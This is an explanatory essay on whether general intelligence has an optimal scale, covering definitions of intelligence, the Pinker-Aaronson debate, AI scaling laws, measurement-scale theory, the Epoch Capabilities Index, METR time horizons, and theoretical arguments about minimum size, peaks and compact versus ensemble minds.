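# Whether general intelligence works best at a certain scale, and how it scales with other capacities

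## What the question means

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have more of it than most animals. Since about 2020, AI companies have built systems with more and more of it, largely by making them bigger, which means giving the networks more adjustable numbers and training them on more text with more computing power. General intelligence might appear only above a certain size, and it might stop improving or even decline past some larger size. It is also unclear which other qualities of a mind, such as knowledge, consistency or honesty, grow along with it.

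The money going into new data centres will buy more copies of a very good assistant if general intelligence levels off a little above the best human minds, but something nobody has dealt with before if it keeps climbing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", a rule of thumb that the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes and disputes. On that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, with no upper limit. Other people suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay of July 2026, discusses that suspicion and the puzzle of why daily life looks much the same even though machines cleverer than people seem to have arrived.

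### Three meanings of general intelligence

The oldest technical sense of "general intelligence" comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He called the shared element g, and psychologists still estimate it from scores on a range of tests. It is a statistical summary of how people differ and doesn't describe what goes on in their heads. It is also hard to apply to machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ score only places a person within a group, and with machines the group changes whenever the technology improves. The paper also describes how the psychologist Raymond Cattell refined the idea by separating fluid intelligence (dealing with new problems) from crystallised intelligence (knowledge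 and skills built up over time). A bigger network could easily gain more of one than of the other.

AI researchers more often mean skill at solving problems across domains, though they disagree about whether intelligence is the skill itself or the ability to learn it. A commentary in *Nature*, quoted in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026), defines general intelligence as enough breadth across domains and enough depth within each. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions, including one from 2019 by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his reason is that a system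 with enough training data can become skilled without any general ability to reason.

The choice of definition matters for questions about scale. If two models have identical test scores but one needed a hundred times as much training data, they are equally intelligent on the *Nature* definition, while on Chollet's the one that needed more data is far less intelligent, because experience counts against it. The everyday working sense, doing well on many kinds of problem including unfamiliar ones, falls between the two. It rewards performance, but a system that has only memorised will struggle with the unfamiliar problems.

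Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to people. In their definition, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, receives observations and collects a reward, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game, a maze or a job. They average the agent's success over every environment whose rules a computer could calculate, giving the simpler ones more weight. An agent that prefers simple rules should therefore score well on average. This preference is part of what people mean by being clever, and ordinary intelligence tests reward it too. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58.

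The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had great depth but almost no breadth. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless without human help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern in the 2023 dispute over whether an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

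Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and deny that even humans are general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player in history and loses to any decent chess program. They take this to show that people are specialists in what evolution needed and cannot see their own blind spots. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a brain general because its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of those. They seem right, but this weakens the case for calling humans general less than they suppose. It means that intelligence is always general over some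 range of tasks, and the human range includes most of what anyone wants from AI. One can still ask how breadth over that range changes with size, though the answer might well be different for another range.

### Whether the concept is empty

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection, that general intelligence is not a power that a machine could have more and more of. He made the case in June 2022, when debate about language models centered on GPT-3, in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker accepts that g is a real measurement, but compares it to horsepower, which doesn't explain how cars move. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment. Goals come from outside, and a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules.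 He therefore thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and expects the future to bring "just better and better gadgets".

Pinker's definition is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's, but he rejects averaging over environments. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, identified the weak step in Pinker's argument. Each strategy is specific to its rules, but generality belongs to whatever produces the strategies, since the same player can work out a strategy for either set of rules and can also drive a car and translate a language.

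Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. In it, a simulation of Einstein's brain runs a thousand times faster than the original and, given the physics of 1904, finds special relativity in hours. Aaronson argued that anyone would call that superintelligent. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", that a thousandfold speed-up makes little difference to a search through an exponentially large space of theories, and that experiments take as long as they take. The point about search fails because, as Aaronson noted, the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's knack for finding shortcuts. A comment by the computer scientist Ernest Davis is harder to answer. A mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers, which suggests that more thinking of the same quality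 may not amount to better thinking.

In a second round the next month, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension too, but nobody can extrapolate the rating to a supervehicle. Pinker also allowed that people might recognise a superintelligence if they met one, and doubted only that one could exist. Aaronson reasonably replied that if people could recognise one, the concept isn't empty, and the remaining question is what physics and engineering permit.

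The argument continued into late 2026. In September, Pinker (2026) recalled the exchange with Aaronson in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, while declining a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3," and he thinks the case for smarter-than-human AI needs nothing deeper than that. Pinker answered at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

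Alexander's reply works up to a point, because a useful ordering does not need a single essence behind it. We can say London is bigger than Oxford without deciding whether size means population or area, since the two agree. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the idea precise for AI. It defines a model's generality as its expected performance across a stated mix of tasks, and assumes no hidden trait called intelligence. The result depends on the mix, and an average can hide important differences, since two models may tie when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. This hardly matters when comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6, but it may decide the ranking of two close rivals.

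Pinker's forecasts have also fared badly. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making GPT-3's silly mistakes. They did stop, and by October 2026 Alexander could point to an unreleased OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If intelligence were only a collection of unrelated mechanisms, it would be odd for scaling up one recipe to improve so many of them together. But the warning about extrapolation still holds. We can rank models without knowing how far apart they are, which is the problem of units.

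### The axes of scale

Scale is the amount of some resource that a mind uses. For brains, it is usually measured by the number of neurons. For AI systems, the resource may be parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), training data, training compute (the total calculation used in training) or thinking time (the computation a trained model spends on a problem before it answers).

Parameters, data and training compute are different measures of scale, though people often talk as if they were interchangeable. Training compute depends on both parameters and data, so a company can use the same amount to train a large network on little data or a small one on a lot. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how DeepMind researchers found diminishing returns from adding either parameters or data without the other. Increasing both is expensive. In a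 comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated that a model a hundred times bigger costs about ten thousand times as much to train.

How people and machines compare depends on the axis of scale. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, which Pinker converted into about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child talks fairly well after three. The machine is therefore far ahead in data, whatever the neuron and parameter counts show. Thinking time is a separate axis, because a user can raise it for a hard question and lower it for the next without changing the network. Davis's plodding physicist, likewise, has a thousand times more thinking time with the same brain. A claim that intelligence stops growing with scale is therefore incomplete until somebody names the axis, since progress could stall in parameters and continue in thinking time.

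### Four meanings of "sweet spot"

The phrase "sweet spot" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

| Claim | Everyday example | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum: general intelligence does not appear below a certain scale | An aeroplane cannot leave the runway below a certain speed | Small systems fail at unfamiliar problems however well people train them, and larger ones succeed |
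| Peak: performance falls beyond a certain scale | Salt improves a soup, then ruins it | Larger systems do worse even with all the data and training they can use |
| Plateau: over some range, more resources add little or nothing | Once a pan of water boils, more gas does not make the water hotter | Scores stay flat over a wide range of scale, on tests that leave room to improve |
| Fixed-budget optimum: one size is best for a given total budget | A fixed sum for a holiday buys two nights somewhere grand or two weeks in a tent, and most people want something in between | With the total held constant, a middling size wins, and the winning size can shift when the total changes |

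People are most likely to confuse a peak with a fixed-budget optimum, which is the best model size for a given amount of compute. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models of different sizes, using the same amount of compute for each. The largest will do worse than the mid-sized ones because the compute ran out before they had trained on enough text. On a graph, this looks like a peak. If the largest models are trained on more data, the decline may disappear, which would mean that their size didn't cause it.

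A model that already scores 98% on a test has almost no room to improve, so a plateau near the top may only mean that the test is too easy. A plateau at one scale is also no evidence about where others lie. Alexander grants that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that this will happen at any particular level, including the human one. That is fair, but not knowing where the ceiling is also gives us no reason to think it is far off.

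### What a power law is

Much of the evidence about AI and scale takes the form of a power law, in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power. For example, the area of a square is its side length to the power of 2, so doubling the side quadruples the area, whatever the original length. When the power is negative, the first quantity shrinks as the second grows. Researchers find that a language model's error, meaning how badly it predicts the next word of text it has not seen, shrinks in this way as more resources go into the model.

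Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the best-known early curves in 2020. Their exponent for model size was −0.076. If the reducible error (the part a better model could get rid of) scales as the number of parameters to that power, a tenfold increase in size removes about 16% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 16% of what is left, so a hundredfold increase removes about 30% in total, and halving the error takes a model roughly 9,000 times as big. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents from −0.07 to −0.35 for error against compute across language, vision and audio, which means that a tenfold increase in compute removes between 15% and 55% of the error.

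A curve like this has no optimal scale, because each tenfold increase removes the same share of the error at every size. It has no minimum, peak or true plateau, although a short stretch can look flat when plotted on ordinary linear axes. If error stopped falling as compute grew, that would count against the law. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think this makes the claim about error properly scientific but also rather dull, since nobody cares about next-word error for its own sake. People care about the further claim that new abilities appear as the error falls, and they argue that supporters of scaling had not said which abilities would appear or when. The error curve is still in use. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI recently shared how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and proposed it as a way of following progress. Perplexity expresses the same next-word error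 as, roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

### Two questions to keep apart

Altman's rule of thumb is that intelligence depends on the logarithm of resources, and that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. The first claim is about how intelligence depends on resources, and the second is about how something else, here economic value, depends on intelligence.

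Intelligence can show diminishing returns to resources even when the value of the work it produces does not. Suppose intelligence rises by one point for every tenfold increase in resources. If each point makes a system's work ten times as valuable, ten times the resources yield ten times the value, so the returns in value don't diminish. If each point only doubles the value, they do. Pinker remarks that scientists working a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold, because experiments would still take as long. His remark is about how much intelligence achieves, so it could be correct even if machine intelligence kept rising as steeply as ever.

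Knowledge, consistency and honesty need the same treatment. A bigger network may hold more facts simply because it has more room, without reasoning any better. If larger models turn out to be more honest, the cause might be their intelligence, their size, or the different way companies train their largest models. A plot of honesty against parameter count cannot separate these causes. Testing whether intelligence itself makes a model more honest requires comparing models that differ in capability but are as similar as possible in size and training.

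## Why the measuring scale decides which claims can be tested

The usual measures of AI can show that one model beats another, but not by how much. This is enough to test whether intelligence peaks at some scale, because a peak only requires some larger model to do worse than some smaller one, by any amount. Diminishing returns means that each equal addition of resources brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Testing that requires knowing the size of each improvement, so the result depends on the units used.

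### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s, a British committee of 19 members debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness could be measured, and failed to agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) suggested asking how the numbers on a scale can be changed without losing the information they carry.

On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. If someone labels cold, mild, warm and hot days 1, 2, 3 and 4, the labels 1, 5, 6 and 100 would do just as well. Switching between these sets of labels is an order-preserving rescaling, which keeps every ranking but can change the sizes of the gaps.

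Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But ratios differ between the two scales, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, and on it the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter.

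Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, though he thought they "try to approximate interval scales". He also warned that averages are unsafe when only the order of the scores is known. Suppose two small models score 0 and 9 on a test, while two large models score 4 each. The small models have the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Taking the square root of every score keeps the ranking the same but gives the large models the higher average, 2 against 1.5.

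### Why AI scores lack equal units

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no popular measure of AI gives a graph of progress a vertical axis on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Such an axis would require the score to track what the test measures, and what the test measures to track what we care about. Both relationships can be loose and the score will still rank systems correctly, but they must be almost exact for it to show how much better one system is than another. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we wouldn't say 50% better.

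Sometimes a test is tightly linked to the trait it stands for. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is very nearly what we mean by speed. Psychologists call this link construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that nobody really cares how a model does on a particular maths benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), because people want to know whether it can do maths well enough to file their taxes.

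A benchmark's designers decide how many problems to include at each level of difficulty, and this choice alone can stretch or compress the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last, it has solved 60 more problems. The same gain could come from a general improvement in mathematics or from learning one missing skill that all 60 problems needed.

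Elo ratings, which chess players use, look more promising. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64% chance of winning, wherever the two stand on the scale. The ratings are based on a measure of strength that is a true ratio scale, since doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone. But the scale measures winning, and Lewis notes that a model which beats another in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 isn't a thousand times better at coding. Even in chess, where the best programs would never lose to a human, few people would call them infinitely better at the game.

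The power laws describe the error in predicting the next word, which is also a precise quantity. Lewis compares this error to reaction time in people. Someone who reacts in half the time is twice as fast but not twice as clever. The power laws therefore do not measure how much intelligence each tenfold increase in compute adds.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works much like an IQ score, and it allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

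score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and the score runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how fast scores rise around that point. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

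Epoch AI has only the scores, and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them together. For the original version, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The current version is Bayesian, so it starts with a wide range of possible values and treats each score as a noisy result around the one the formula predicts. The noise follows a beta distribution, which, like the scores, is limited to values between 0 and 1. The published ECI is the average of the values that remain plausible, with a 90% range around it.

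The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI could therefore choose the zero and the unit freely, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different ones for temperature. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while GPT-5 was at about 2.65 in the 2025 paper.

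The choice of σ matters more because it determines how large the gaps are. Suppose four successive models, A to D, score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Unit | A | B | C | D | Gains from one model to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 23, 15 and 7 points: slowing |
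| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1 and 1: steady |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 19 | 1.7, 4.6 and 11.7: speeding up |

All three rows put the models in the same order. The logistic curve converts log-odds into accuracy, so fitting it to these scores shows steady growth in capability. If Epoch AI instead assumed that scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the same four models would show slowing growth. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their data just as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic curve.

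Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice. The two curves differ mainly for scores near the top and bottom of a test, and a model that scores close to 100% on an easy benchmark may score around 50% on a harder one. Changing the curve would alter the gap between two neighbouring models but not the overall pattern.

A deeper difficulty is that the formula gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. We could measure capability on another scale, C′ = g(C), where g is any strictly increasing function. If we then redrew each benchmark's curve as σ(α_b(g⁻¹(C′) − D_b)), every predicted score would stay the same. The only reason to prefer C to C′ is that C gives all the benchmarks the same S-shape. Nobody has shown why science questions, coding tasks and geography quizzes should all depend on general capability through the same curve. If their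 shapes may differ, we can recover only the order of the models from their scores.

Epoch AI nevertheless calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues put the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 of their units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1, but many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that the early data are too sparse. Lewis offers the simpler explanation that the gaps come from the modelling assumptions and were unlikely to match anyone's sense of progress.

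Benchmarks also change with the models, since designers want tests that separate the latest systems. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. This might explain some of the apparent speed-up in the ECI since 2024, though Lewis admits that a real speed-up would produce the same pattern.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon isn't how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that there are about 230 tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times,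 and each attempt is scored as a pass or fail.

METR then fits a curve that Lewis writes as P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability. A steady rise in capability therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon when it is measured in hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. ECI charts and time-horizon charts therefore largely show the same progress in different units.

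Hours are an odd unit for measuring intelligence. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. If intelligence were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more intelligence than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The measurements are rough, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a 95% range for Opus 4.5 from under two hours to more than twenty. But the same oddity arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

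Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in AI time horizons comes from how long people take on tasks. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of that time. Someone without the training might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly, but we wouldn't say the student is hundreds of times better at maths. On this view, steady progress in AI would produce exponentially growing horizons simply because METR measures difficulty in human hours. That seems plausible, but the scores would look the same if AI capability itself were growing exponentially.

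### What survives a change of units

Some claims about how intelligence changes with scale depend on the units used to measure intelligence, but the location of a peak does not. Let I(s) be measured intelligence at scale s, and let f be an order-preserving rescaling whose slope is always positive. On the new scale, intelligence is f(I(s)), and its slope is f′(I(s)) × I′(s). Since f′ is positive, the new curve rises, falls and is flat wherever the old one was, so a peak stays at the same value of s.

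Returns diminish when the slope is falling, which on the old scale means that I″ is negative. On the new scale, the slope's rate of change is f″(I) × (I′)² + f′(I) × I″. Wherever intelligence is still rising, a suitable choice of f can make the first term large enough to outweigh the negative second term, so growth that slows on the old scale accelerates on the new one.

Under Altman's rule, intelligence equals the logarithm of resources (I = log s), so returns diminish. If we measure intelligence by e^I instead, it equals s and grows in proportion to resources. If we measure it by e^(2I), it equals s² and accelerates. All three measures rank models in the same order, so until someone defines a unit of intelligence, the rule means only that more resources make a model more intelligent.

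| Claim | Can an order-preserving rescaling overturn it? |
|---|---|
| Performance falls beyond a certain scale (a peak) | No |
| One size is best for a fixed budget | No, the same size still wins |
| Scores are exactly flat over some range (a plateau) | No, but scores that are merely almost flat can turn into a steep climb |
| Nothing improves until a certain scale (a minimum) | No, but it can change how sudden the improvement looks |
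| Models that rank higher in capability also rank higher in honesty | No, because a rank correlation uses only the order |
| Returns diminish or accelerate | Yes |
| One model is twice as intelligent as another | Yes |

These guarantees hold only if the test ranks the models in the right order. A test that has become too easy cannot do this, and even METR's enlarged set of tasks was close to that point, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Vaintrob notes that a very badly designed benchmark could also reverse the order by giving more capable models lower scores, which would create a false peak.

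A peak in an average of several scores may depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose one model solves 40% of a benchmark's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest, while a larger one solves 60% and 5%. The larger model has a lower average only if the hardest problems carry enough weight, and rescaling the two scores separately can change which average is higher. A peak is far more convincing if it appears on each test separately.

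### Units that matter in themselves

A good reply is that some units matter for their own sake. Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures such as the profits an AI agent earns or the time it saves people, and with Elo ratings for anyone interested in winning games. A company that gets twice the profit from a new model doesn't need to know whether the model is twice as intelligent. Whether returns diminish in these units is an ordinary factual question. Lewis agrees up to a point and thinks that money "stinks the least".

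But the answer will be about money, which can exaggerate differences in ability. The greatest footballers earn many times what a typical professional does, yet they don't run ten times faster or kick ten times harder. One likely reason is that winners get most of the rewards in football, even when they are only slightly better. An AI model that is slightly better than its rivals might similarly attract most of the customers.

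Measurements in useful units can also conflict. Lewis observes that during 2025 and 2026 the time horizon of the leading models rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. Choosing a sensible unit doesn't make it safe to extend a trend, either. One reader of Lewis's essay calculated that Anthropic's revenue, at its current growth rate, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

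We can use ordinary judgement to go somewhat beyond ranking and compare the sizes of some gaps. Lewis points out that even without a unit of democracy, we can tell that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 was plainly larger than the progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which is a good reason not to treat hours of time horizon as units of intelligence. Such judgements can rule out absurd scales, but they are too coarse to settle whether returns to scale are gently diminishing or gently accelerating.

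## Theoretical arguments for a minimum, a best size and an upper limit

Changing the unit of intelligence does not move a minimum, a peak or a flat plateau, so theorists can argue about them without first agreeing on a unit.

### Generality as all or nothing

One argument for a minimum treats generality as something a mind either has or lacks. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI, compares generality to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies can't do this, even with a longer display.

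The argument starts from the premise that people can think about anything mathematics can describe. When something is too complicated, they group its parts, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. The argument also assumes that every mind is smaller than the world around it and so needs such summaries. A mind can't know in advance what they will look like. For example, the rules of storytelling have little to do with the rules of grammar. A mind that copes with the world in general must therefore be able to form any new concept and plan with it straight away. Someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses can hear the rules and work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game. The essay's last premise is that a mind either has this ability or doesn't, with nothing in between.

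Even if all of this is right, it establishes a threshold in design, not in size. The essay itself calls Turing-completeness a low bar, and very small computers meet it. Engineers combined universal computers with planning programs decades ago without producing general intelligence. Deriving a minimum size requires the further premise that a general planner is useful only to a mind that already has a large store of knowledge and rules of thumb. That is plausible, but such a store can grow gradually, so the threshold would not be sharp in terms of scale.

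The essay also concedes that a system may need time to make full use of its generality. The general part of the mind might have few resources at first, and older habits might often override it. *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for many thousands of years with a modern-sized brain before building cities. This concession makes the theory compatible with gradual progress but hard to test, because a threshold followed by slow growth looks the same from outside as no threshold.

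Culture is a simpler explanation of the human jump. Brains changed little between the hunter-gatherers and the cities, while human abilities grew enormously. Language let each generation start from what the last one had learned. Other animals may have much the same learning mechanisms but far less knowledge to learn from. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also attribute much more of the recent growth in human abilities to culture than to genes in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. They add that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting.

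Culture explains the timing better than a new mental mechanism does, but it doesn't explain why only humans accumulated so much culture. Perhaps a modest increase in memory or in the capacity for language was enough. In that case there would still be a minimum for learning from others.

The essay puts large language models below its line. According to the essay, they hold a vast stock of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in, so a model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 just puts the new name into a method for sums that it already has. The essay also predicts that systems below the line will be useless for intellectual progress. But Genewein and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes result and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the things AI has produced. Either language models have crossed the line without anyone noticing, or systems below it can do original mathematics, and in both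 cases the line matters less than the essay supposes.

### A minimum that rises with breadth

Mathematics provides one firm link between the size of a mind and its breadth. It concerns programs that must learn to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

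*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For any predictor, we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its next guess, so that it is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, because it only has to run the predictor and flip the answer. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself, even with unlimited data and computing power.

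This minimum rises steadily with the range of problems, and generality does not appear at any particular size. The minimum may also be quite low for the problems people care about, because natural patterns are not chosen to defeat a particular predictor, and the same paper shows that some predictors can learn certain sequences vastly more complex than themselves. Complexity is also different from the number of parameters, which limits how complex a network can be but does not determine how complex it is. For example, a network with a billion parameters all set to zero is very simple.

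### Whether limited room makes a mind more general

The usual argument for a best size starts from the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to find abstractions, short descriptions that cover many cases. Good abstractions are harder to find than individual cases are to store, so a mind with plenty of room will go on storing cases. A mind with little room that keeps meeting new situations has to look for rules. The human skull has to fit through a pelvis built for walking upright at birth, and this limit on brain size may have pushed our ancestors towards abstraction. On this view, a much larger AI model may have more knowledge but less understanding, and a law that limited the size of models might lead to more intelligent ones.

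A learner that has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 could store all one million answers in a table, or it could learn to carry. If it has room for only 10,000 answers, it has to learn to carry to get every sum right, but a larger learner with room for a million can get them all right without understanding addition. If the numbers go up to 999,999, the table needs a trillion entries, which is too many for the larger learner to store.

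The pressure to find rules therefore depends on how much room a mind has relative to the variety of problems it meets. There may well be a best size for a given body of experience, but more varied experience raises it. This resembles the fixed-budget optimum, with experience in place of the budget, and the peak would not remain if a larger mind learned enough.

The argument also assumes that minds compress only because they lack room. If a teacher always sets new sums, memorized answers are useless, however many the pupil can store. The way companies train language models also rewards compression directly. Better prediction lets a text be stored in fewer bits, because a word to which the predictor gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a 1 in 2 chance takes one bit, and a word with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten. Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet-scale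 data as a rough approximation to universal compression that improves with scale. This bit count leaves out the size of the model, so a model could achieve a low count by storing the whole text in its parameters. Experiments are needed to find out how often large networks do this.

Tight limits also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues point out that building assumptions into a system lets it learn from less data, because it has fewer possibilities to search, but usually lowers the best performance it can reach. A learner with room for only one rule may learn addition quickly and then have no room for multiplication.

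The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whose view Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks the pressure toward abstraction comes from communication. People can process far more information than they can say or hear, so they need rich models of the world and of each other to convey a lot in a few words. Machines may not need such models because they exchange information so quickly. Lawrence's key quantity is a mind's internal processing capacity divided by its rate of input and output. A larger brain with the same slow speech has a higher ratio, so by this argument extra size should encourage abstraction. AI systems that learn from human writing also seem to pick up many human abstractions ready-made, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

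### One method or many

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory essay, describes two ways general intelligence might work. The compact hypothesis is that a single efficient method handles nearly every kind of real-world problem. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such method exists, and a general mind consists of many narrow problem-solvers and something that selects, combines or creates them.

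The two hypotheses imply different returns to scale. If general intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field helps in the others. If it is an ensemble, a mind has to learn each field separately. The essay finds that extra accuracy within one field soon earns very little, at least where people profit from predictions as they do in betting or insurance. It concludes that returns to intelligence are much steeper if intelligence is compact, and that if it is an ensemble, a strongly superhuman mind might never be worth building.

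But the lack of transfer does not by itself make returns flatter. Suppose there are *n* equally important fields, and putting *R* units of resources into a field produces skill *f(R)*. With *R* units in total, a compact mind scores *n · f(R)*, because all its resources count in every field. An ensemble that divides them equally among the fields scores *n · f(R/n)*. The ensemble needs *n* times the resources to reach the same score, but its curve is otherwise the same. For example, if there are ten fields and each tenfold increase in resources adds one point of skill in a field, every tenfold increase adds ten points to the total score of either kind of mind.

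The hypotheses lead to different predictions when new fields keep appearing. A compact mind would already be competent in a new field, while an ensemble would have to learn it from scratch. A commenter on the essay asked why an AI couldn't learn all the fields, since it can run in parallel. Copying the trained AI would make this cheaper, because a company would pay for the training only once.

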